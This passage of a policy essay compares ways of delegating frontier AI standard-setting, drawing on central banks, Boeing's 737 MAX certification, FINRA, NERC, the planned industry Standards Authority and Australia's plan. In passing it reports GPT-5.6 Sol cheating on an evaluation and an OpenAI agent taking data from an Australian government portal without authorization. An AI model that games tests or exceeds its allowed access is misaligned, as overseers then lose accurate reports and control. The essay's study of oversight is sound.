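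Under this argument, and contrary to the ally principle, the best trustee may be one that disagrees with the legislature. The economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a society can do better with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but not with one who cares only about inflation. An AI standards body chosen for credibility should probably be somewhat stricter than the legislature, because its job is to refuse waivers that the legislature would later want to grant.

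Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, concludes that the fiduciary principle, a trustee's duty to those it serves, should be central to how such bodies work. In an article on the European Community, Majone (2000) warns that growing parliamentary influence over the European Commission made the Commission's commitments less credible, and suggests giving independent agencies more power.

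If legislators followed this reasoning, they would attach few controls to powers they delegated for credibility. Franchino (2002) tested this on 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the Commission. In general, the provisions that delegated for credibility were more closely associated with statutory constraints than those that delegated for efficiency. European lawmakers may have ignored the theory, or they may have wanted a body that was free from daily instructions but still had firm limits on its powers. A legislature could sensibly want the same for AI.

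In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) places limits on regulators' independence. He argues that narrow objectives, publicly stated reasons and fair procedures can keep regulators accountable, replacing much of the political supervision they would otherwise need. He also thinks elected politicians should make decisions that mainly redistribute resources between groups. Decisions about acceptable AI risk are partly redistributive, since developers and users receive much of the benefit of a permissive standard while everyone bears the risk.

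### When trust works better than sanctions

In *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge considers when a principal should rely on trust. She compares choosing a good agent with rewarding and punishing an agent after the fact. Selection works when some candidates already want what the principal wants, for their own reasons, and the principal can identify them. The more likely both conditions are, the more sense it makes to put resources into choosing agents rather than monitoring them.

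Her later chapter, *A Contingency Theory of Accountability* (2014), applies the same contrast to accountability. Under sanction-based accountability, the principal monitors the agent and punishes failure. Under trust-based accountability, the agent explains its decisions and answers questions, mostly without the threat of punishment. Mansbridge argues that the choice between them should depend on whether trust in the agent is justified. Each form also reinforces itself. For example, people who are constantly checked learn that nobody trusts them. She expects many good arrangements to combine the two, relying mainly on selection with some sanctions in reserve.

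Under these conditions, the case for delegation could differ among bodies in AI. A legislature could examine the record of an evaluator who has spent ten years publishing unwelcome results about several developers. A new organization with no past decisions would give it much less to examine. A company judging its own model fails the first condition, even if its staff are sincere, because it earns money from the release and bears only part of the harm.

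### The case for trusting an AI standards body

The best argument for making a frontier AI standards body a trustee is that nobody can write good instructions for it. For example, no legislature would have anticipated the question of how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and a capable body will meet such cases regularly. Having to ask permission each time will make it slow, and having to follow the letter of an old instruction may lead it to give a confident answer that its own experts know is wrong.

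Legislators may also be able to recognize an honest, competent evaluator even if they cannot judge whether that evaluator chose the right scoring convention. If so, they would use their limited knowledge better by selecting evaluators carefully than by reviewing each decision. Review could even make decisions worse by rewarding those that look good to outsiders. An evaluator who expects a hearing after every mistake may choose a familiar but uninformative test over a better one that is harder to defend.

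Heavy monitoring can also weaken the motivation that made people worth trusting. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one player decided how much of 120 points to give up, and a recipient got double that amount. The recipient could first require a minimum contribution. When the available minimum was 10 points, contributions averaged about 23 if the recipient chose not to impose it and about 17.5 if the recipient did. Many participants took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less.

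Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and confirmed that control crowded out motivation, but found that this effect was usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. A laboratory game with students also differs greatly from a safety evaluator's work. Crowding out is therefore a reason to avoid pointless checks, but only a weak reason to abandon checks that could catch a serious error.

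A legislature's ignorance of AI is also a limited reason to delegate, because the legislature may misjudge the candidates as easily as it would misjudge their decisions. Many of the most competent candidates have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or may want to join one.

### Two proposals from 2026

The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) would create a trustee outside government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he starts from the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which by his account left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The president could therefore dismiss the leaders of any new AI regulator at will, so they would lack the secure tenure a trustee needs.

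Gadinis argues that companies have already built much of what a regulator would demand. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But companies can't supply an independent check that they followed their own process. He points to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was meant to restrain the chief executive and failed when it tried. Gadinis proposes a written standard that frontier developers must satisfy and a corps of auditors to verify that they did.

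Gadinis takes accounting as his model. The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, which he describes as a club for its first quarter century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a reform separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Members worked full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained only one power, a veto over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. This is close to Mansbridge's selection model, because the public authorities vet the board's members and leave the decisions to them. Under Gadinis's model, AI developers would still face auditors.

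The accounting board had help that an AI board would lack. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, a US government analysis, the SEC can treat a private body's accounting principles as authoritative only after finding that the body meets legal criteria. It currently recognizes the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which Gadinis describes as having the same design. But by his account of *Slaughter*, the SEC now answers to the president too. A president who disliked a standard could pressure the SEC, and through it the board. The private design makes political interference slower and more visible but doesn't prevent it.

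Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, wants more federal involvement. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a US standards body that would be either a public-private partnership with federal oversight or a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay top researchers and run large tests.

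The body would write assessment protocols and decide which benchmark scores make a model "Frontier-class". Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved effective and robust, these models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass it before release in the American market. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger justified one. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

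Hassabis presents this flexibility as the main advantage, since the body could adapt as fast as the technology. It would also give a single organization very broad discretion to decide whom the rules cover, what the tests measure, what counts as a pass and possibly how fast the industry moves. The proposal sets no level of acceptable risk for the body to apply, and the body would develop its first tests in consultation with the developers it will judge. The case for granting this much discretion depends almost entirely on the board, and Hassabis says little about who would appoint it.

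The idea quickly gained powerful supporters, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) calls this an "FAA for AI", after the Federal Aviation Administration.

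### Central banks

Central banks are the most successful example of delegation to trustees. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law allows the president to remove them only for cause. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write a public letter explaining why. This is accountability through explanation, and it works because everyone can see when inflation has missed the target.

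Early evidence favored central bank independence. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. Independence showed no clear link with growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to harm either.

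Later research complicated this. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. There, the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation, because a government can dismiss a governor whatever the statute says. Adam Posen (1993) argued that independence might not cause low inflation, because countries whose financial sectors strongly oppose inflation tend to get both. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) combined the results of 59 studies and found signs of publication bias, but still found an effect after correcting for it.

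Independence probably helps, but less than the first comparisons suggested, and legal protection explains only part of the benefit. Posen's objection matters for AI because it implies that a trustee needs a constituency that will defend it when its decisions hurt. Developers will always have a strong interest in a particular release, while a strict standard benefits the whole public, who may never learn that it protected them.

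Central banks also have advantages that an AI standards body would lack. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out tests for independent agencies. Broadly, the legislature should be able to specify the goal, society's preferences about it should be settled, and there should be a real commitment problem. Experts should also have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and the agency shouldn't have to make major choices about values or distribution.

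Frontier AI clearly passes Tucker's test on commitment but does badly on most of the others. A goal such as "acceptable risk" has no agreed measure, the public hasn't settled how much risk it will tolerate, and nobody knows how well safety evaluations predict real harm. Tucker's tests would therefore support independence much more strongly for narrower tasks, such as deciding whether an evaluation is valid, than for setting the level of risk.

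Central banks also fail in ways people notice quickly. American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022 and British inflation 11.1% that October, and critics could point to official figures within weeks. An AI standards body may have no such figures, so it could take years to tell a competent trustee from a negligent one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The American aviation regulator trusted the staff of Boeing, a company it was regulating. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

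American law had long let the FAA delegate aircraft certification to private individuals. When Boeing developed the MAX, it selected employees to represent the FAA inside the company. The FAA could decide what to delegate and take work back. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, or 87%, to Boeing. An agency official told the *New York Times* that Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work by 2018. Both figures are poor measures of risk, because a plan for a minor cabin fitting counts as much as one for the flight controls. The FAA also delegated the assessment that covered MCAS to Boeing.

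The FAA had serious reasons to delegate. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone in government, and the usual argument for deferring to AI developers is that they likewise know their own systems best.

The official inquiries disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which the FAA and NASA worked with nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA was too little involved, and understood MCAS too poorly, to assess it independently. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended the certification system as effective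 and concluded that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer.

In September 2020, the House transportation committee's majority staff reached the harshest conclusions. They described commercial pressure, information concealed from the FAA, and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the regulator. They cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding representatives reported potential undue pressure. The Justice Department later charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about a change that let MCAS operate in a much wider range of conditions.

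The inquiries differ on whether the structure caused the crashes, but they agree that the FAA understood little about MCAS. This is the most relevant point for AI. The FAA still had the formal authority to reclaim work from Boeing, but it didn't know which work to reclaim. Boeing's certification staff also failed Mansbridge's conditions from the start, since their employer gained from a quick approval. The case is a warning against trusting experts whose employer chose them, paid them and could harm their careers, rather than against trusting experts in general.

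Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it inside a manufacturer and assign its own advisers to them. Supervisors who interfere with these individuals' work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA can't delegate the finding of compliance for certain critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

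A similar rule for AI would let an outside body handle familiar tests and require a public authority to examine any new capability or safeguard first. It would also require the developer to say what had changed, because the FAA's experience shows that a regulator can't investigate a feature it doesn't know about. An agency that can block releases from its first day, as Amodei wants, would still face this problem, as the FAA did even though it had the power to refuse to certify the MAX.

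### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The body that developers are now planning would have less public supervision than either the FAA's arrangement with Boeing or the Hassabis proposal. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body inspired by that proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information.

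The companies first wanted federal oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that after Hassabis published his essay, the White House reviewed a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. According to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House told the companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved. The companies now plan to proceed alone, though some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

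Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Authority would set the qualifications for independent auditors and support outside organizations that test models before release. It would also write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents and define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. The working group hasn't agreed on whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members think it should, because they believe CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

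These modest-sounding tasks involve much of the discretion that matters. Many of the companies' existing promises are so broad that whoever defines them decides how strict they are. A body that decides who qualifies as an auditor also influences every later audit.

Candidates for its leadership reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Reports conflict on how serious these discussions are. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached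 Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the working group had not formally contacted some of the people on its list.

Several of these people have public records on which a selection could be based, and the list includes people from more than one party. Christiano's two current roles show how hard it is to find someone who knows the field and has no tie to a developer. Even an excellent appointment would not settle what happens when that person's term ends, or whether the founders could end it early.

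The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models it covers. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". His complaint is about competition, but it also bears on trust, because the companies that choose the standard-setters would set terms for rivals that had no part in the choice.

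The founders hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December no reliable source had reported a launch, and claims of an earlier launch came from weak sources. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

### Can a body be a trustee if no public authority chose it?

A private founder doesn't automatically disqualify a trustee. Private donors often set up charitable trusts for the public's benefit. But the law then binds the trustee to the stated purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general can usually sue a trustee for ignoring it. The donor can't take the money back just because a decision was inconvenient.

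By that test, the reported plan would not make the Authority a trustee of the public. The Authority would judge the same three companies that choose its leaders and presumably provide most of its money. No statute gives it a purpose, and no public official could enforce one. *The Information* and later reports mention no rule that would stop the founders from withdrawing. Unless they add one, the Authority will be closer to an agent of the companies, even if its leaders are independent-minded.

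Majone's argument allows a more favourable reading. Each developer may want to move more carefully but fear that the others won't. If all of them gave a common body powers that they couldn't take back, each could believe the others' promises. The Authority would then be a trustee for the companies, and the public would benefit indirectly. This would be valuable, but the founders would have to actually give up control. The first real evidence of whether they had would come when the Authority ruled against one of them shortly before a major release.

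The White House's part in this also falls short of delegation. *Two logics of indirect governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2016) uses "orchestration" for cases in which a government enlists a voluntary intermediary to pursue a shared goal. Telling the companies to agree among themselves comes close to this. An orchestrator does not have to design or supervise an agent, but it has little control if the intermediary's goal turns out to differ from its own.

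*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* argues that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. It proposes an audit standards board that gives the people affected a continuing role. Gadinis would probably reply that the body setting accounting standards also began as a club. But that club changed because a regulator refused to accept its rules, and the change took more than 25 years. No public body is in the same position to reject the Authority's rules, and there may not be that much time with frontier AI.

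### Trusting each company separately

The voluntary White House accord, under which each company picks its own auditor, asks for even less collective authority. On 3 December 2026, administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from gaining unexpected access to digital or technical systems |
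| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor or held a meeting, but they do much less to establish how good its controls must be. Each company can write its own "internal" standards, so an auditor may end up confirming that a company met a weak one. The order is also odd, since companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check.

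A wider pledge has similar gaps. In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" that commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that enforcement remains unclear and that Google and Meta hadn't signed.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks no single public or private organization should govern AI safety and that each company should take responsibility for its own products. There is a reasonable case for this. A company knows its own models best, and its reputation is at stake when they fail. Separate approaches also prevent one mistaken standard from weakening every developer's safeguards at once, and they spare companies from having to trust competitors to write fair rules.

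But this arrangement relies on trust in companies that nobody selected for the task. It works only if each company's interest in avoiding disaster is strong enough, and Boeing's was about as strong as a company's can be. The crashes killed its customers' passengers, grounded its best-selling aircraft for 20 months in the United States and cost it billions of dollars. The prospect of such losses did not stop its staff from misjudging MCAS or concealing how it worked. An AI developer may also lose less than Boeing did, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people who had never used its product, and investigators might not be able to trace the harm to a particular model.

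## Delegation based on accountability

If a legislature doubts that it can pick a trustworthy standards body, or that the body will stay trustworthy once it has power, it can delegate the work but keep control of the results. The body takes instructions and shows its work to an overseer, who can overturn its decisions or take away its powers.

### The tools of control

An overseer can give the body instructions in advance, such as a ceiling on a cut-off or a deadline for having a test ready. It can require reports on what the body has done and carry out its own inspections. It can also review a decision and approve it, reject it or send it back. Sanctions range from cutting the body's budget to dismissing its leaders or taking away its rule-making power.

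These tools depend on one another. A legislature can't fairly punish a standards body for ignoring instructions it was never given, and the body's reports on its own work are of little use unless someone checks that work.

The simplest model of sanctions compares what an agent gains by disobeying with what it expects to lose. If disobedience is worth *g*, the overseer detects it with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, the agent obeys when

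*p·F > g*

The same inequality applies further down the chain, between a regulator and a developer. Suppose a developer gains $60 million by releasing a model 30 days before its safeguards are ready. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a single violation would cost it $30 million, so it would net $30 million even if it were certain to be caught. If the government caught half of such cases, the penalty would have to exceed $120 million to deter the developer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that fines from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission are little more than a routine expense for such companies. It considers the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) power to keep a drug off the market more effective.

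Fines make less sense against a standards body, since its money comes from taxpayers or from the industry. The sanctions that matter are overturning its decisions and dismissing its officials. Even these are weak if the body employs most of the people who understand the subject, because the legislature would have few others to replace them with.

### Routine inspection and complaints

In the early 1980s, many scholars thought that Congress neglected oversight, because its committees seldom examined what agencies were doing. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress had chosen a different kind of oversight, which they likened to a fire alarm. Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it steps in when someone complains. They contrasted this with "police-patrol"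 oversight, in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol covers only a small sample of decisions, and many of those are ones that nobody minds. With alarms, other people search at their own expense and find the violations that voters care about. Legislators can also take credit for fixing problems that people bring to them.

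The method depends on someone noticing the harm and reporting it truthfully. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines whether legislators who delegate to a more expert agent abdicate their power. It concludes that this depends on whether they can learn from informants who may have reasons to mislead them. Legislators can learn something if the informant shares their interests, faces a penalty for lying or must visibly spend money or effort to speak up. A rival developer's complaint about a lax standard is therefore weak evidence if complaining takes no money or effort, and better evidence if a false claim carries a penalty.

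Complaint-driven oversight suits AI safety standards poorly, because a weak standard may go unnoticed for years. Even an incident can stay hidden. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and took information without authorization, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. OpenAI did not alert the government until September. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's message went to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day.

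Employees could raise the alarm earlier, since they see problems before outsiders do. But former employees told a British parliamentary inquiry about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking out, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Legal protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports would help, but neither would reveal a danger that the developer had not noticed. Frontier AI therefore probably needs more routine inspection than most fields do.

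### Procedure as a means of control

Inspections and complaints both check a body after it has acted. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) adds a second type of control, the procedures that a body must follow before it acts. A legislature can set these procedures without knowing what the body should decide, as long as it knows whose interests it wants the body to consider.

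Under American administrative law, an agency normally has to publish a draft rule, accept comments and respond to the important ones. The delay gives affected groups time to alert their representatives before the agency commits itself. A legislature can also give favoured groups more influence over the agency by granting them a seat on a committee or a right to sue.

The burden of proof is a particularly strong procedural control. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, regulators generally had to show that a chemical was dangerous before they could restrict it. Legislators writing an AI statute have to make the same choice, which determines whether an inconclusive test, such as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, counts against the developer or the regulator.

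Administrative procedures don't always help the people Congress had in mind. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, by Steven Balla, examines a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. Balla found that during the comment process the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the doctors the reform was supposed to benefit. He concludes that this procedure did not give Congress influence over the agency, but leaves open whether Congress had influence by other means. An agency taking public comment on an AI standard could easily respond more to developers than to the people the standard is meant to protect, because developers have the most to lose and can afford the most detailed submissions.

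### FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis proposed as a model for AI, works under unusually close supervision. Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Congress authorized such self-regulatory bodies in 1938 and placed them under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

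FINRA generally can't change a rule by itself. It files the proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or up to 90 if it extends the period, to approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings. Proceedings can stretch the total to 240 days. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws and can't reject it just because it would have written a different one.

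Some changes, such as fees and minor housekeeping rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. If the SEC misses its final deadline on any other proposal, the law treats the rule as approved. For AI, this approval by default could matter more than the formal power to approve rules. An overseer with too few experts would often miss deadlines, and the industry's rules would then take effect without anyone in government evaluating them.

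The SEC can also add to, change or cancel a self-regulatory organization's rules without waiting for a proposal, as long as it first gives public notice and a chance to comment. In 1980 it used this power to stop stock exchanges from restricting where their members could trade newly listed shares. In 1990 a federal appeals court threw out a rule on shareholder voting rights that the SEC had imposed under the same power, because the rule went beyond the purposes of the securities laws. The SEC also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties, and in serious cases it can remove an organization's officers or revoke its registration. FINRA now faces constitutional challenges in court.

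These powers did not prevent a serious failure at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied the prices dealers quoted for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the association for failing to police its market. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement.

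The SEC had held most of its powers over the association for decades, yet two outsiders exposed the practice, using public price data. Frontier AI has no comparable public record. Outsiders can't see most safety tests, and Nguyen and colleagues note that even evaluators get access only under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. FINRA, by contrast, can demand documents and testimony from any member and expel one that refuses.

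AI tests also raise a secrecy problem that FINRA doesn't have. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. A body can't publish a draft test for comment if doing so would let developers train for it or help someone build a weapon. Its overseer would have to review such tests in private, without the outside scrutiny that worked in 1994.

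### NERC and the federal energy regulator

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the American power grid. It began as a voluntary industry association. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005, after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Christopher Covino, in a 2024 article for the think tank CEPA, proposes this arrangement as a model for AI, partly because he thinks Congress would accept it more readily than a new regulator that writes the rules itself. He says that the NERC arrangement took decades to evolve and that an AI version would need a technically competent overseer.

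The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, has less power over NERC's standards than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. FERC can approve a proposed standard or send it back. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write or amend one itself. The law also requires it to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. Besides respect for that expertise, a practical reason for these limits is that the grid crosses the Canadian border and Canadian authorities use NERC's standards too. If FERC rewrote the standards alone, the two countries could have different rules for one system.

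NERC normally needs a two-thirds vote from the industry before its board adopts a standard. How fast this works has varied enormously:

| Step | Physical security | Cold weather |
|---|---|---|
| Event that exposed the problem | April 2013: gunmen damage 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California | February 2011: freezing power plants cause blackouts in Texas and the Southwest |
| Call for a compulsory standard | March 2014: FERC orders one within 90 days | July 2019: a joint staff report recommends steps that include one, with no deadline |
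| NERC files the standard | May 2014 | June 2021 |
| FERC approves it | November 2014 | August 2021 |
| Standard takes effect | October 2015 | April 2023 |

FERC approved the physical-security standard 19 months after the attack. The first cold-weather standard took ten and a half years, during which the industry relied on voluntary guidance. In February 2021, while NERC was still drafting, another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the state counted 246 deaths. Nobody can say how many of these deaths an earlier standard would have prevented, because failures in the gas supply, which NERC doesn't regulate, were also a major cause of the outages.

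After the 2021 approval, NERC filed a stricter standard in 2022, but the standard let power plants declare that technical or commercial reasons prevented them from preparing for the cold. FERC approved it in February 2023 and ordered NERC to replace these declarations with objective criteria. FERC found the next version still too vague in June 2024 and approved a third in September 2025. An overseer with the power to write even one paragraph of a standard might have finished in 2023.

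The deadline probably explains much of the difference, but the two tasks also differed. The physical-security standard applied to a small number of critical sites, whose owners had to assess the risk, write a security plan and have a third party review it. Cold-weather protection meant expensive work at many power plants, whose owners vote on NERC's standards. Writing the physical-security standard quickly also left flaws in it. FERC had to order NERC to remove an undefined word, and NERC's 2023 review found that the instructions for assessing risk needed to be clearer.

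A legislature that copied this model for AI should expect an industry body to work quickly when the overseer sets a deadline and the rules give companies plenty of flexibility, but much more slowly on anything that costs companies a lot. NERC's board can now bypass the usual industry vote if it would block a response to a FERC order. An AI statute could go further by letting the overseer impose its own temporary standard whenever the industry body misses a deadline.

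### The case for strict accountability in AI

The argument for close control is that the public bears much of the risk while developers gain from each release, so a body that depends on developers for information, money or staff is under constant pressure to adopt their views. Choosing the body carefully can reduce this pressure, but it gives the public no remedy if the choice turns out badly.

The industry's record adds to the case. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists conditions for any federal law, the first of which is that developers must not set the standards alone. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,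 takes a similar view for Britain. It argues that ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, that the AI Security Institute should supply evidence, and that a separate regulator should have power to pause training or block a release. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each now judges its models against its own threshold.

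ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a way to apply this principle. The proposal covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would give input on the standards, but a federal regulator would write them and revise them on a fixed cycle. The government could later let private verifiers help check whether a developer follows its published framework, which ARI treats as a technical task. But ARI would never let the government delegate the decision on whether the framework is good enough, because that decision affects public policy.

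The plan limits the government too. Named senior officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Such limits look more attractive next to current American practice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and find it less transparent,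 accountable and stable than ordinary rules. Developers can therefore also benefit from formal accountability, because it lets them know what the government can demand and challenge those demands.

Under ARI's design, each revision could relax technical requirements but could never lower the margin of safety below the previous level. This rule stops developers from gradually weakening a standard, but it is harder to defend because it also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the regulator overestimated a danger in its first cycle, it would have to keep the excessive margin or claim that a looser rule was just as safe.

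### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026, Australia announced a plan to divide enforcement and technical work between two bodies. A new regulator would enforce the law and could seek "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute, which the government first set up to advise existing regulators, would supply technical knowledge and carry out the independent safety assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

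The duties Piper Alderman lists for frontier companies include managing serious risks, publishing their safety frameworks and adapting when the standards change. The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider new criminal laws. One option is an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

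The split lets the institute's researchers work with developers without also having to fine them, and the regulator doesn't need the developers' goodwill. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the regulator would have the formal authority and the institute much of the real authority, because a regulator without its own experts could do little except endorse the institute's findings. The regulator would need enough technical staff to notice a weak assessment, even if it couldn't repeat the whole test.

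Finding such people is the most immediate problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, criticised the plan for not addressing skills and for setting no requirements for the testers themselves. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

A parliamentary committee has since suggested in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarizes, that evaluators could carry out the assessments inside the laboratories, with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. For companies that train their models abroad, as all the leading ones currently do, the committee suggests relying on the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend partly on institutes that answer to other governments.

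### What close oversight costs

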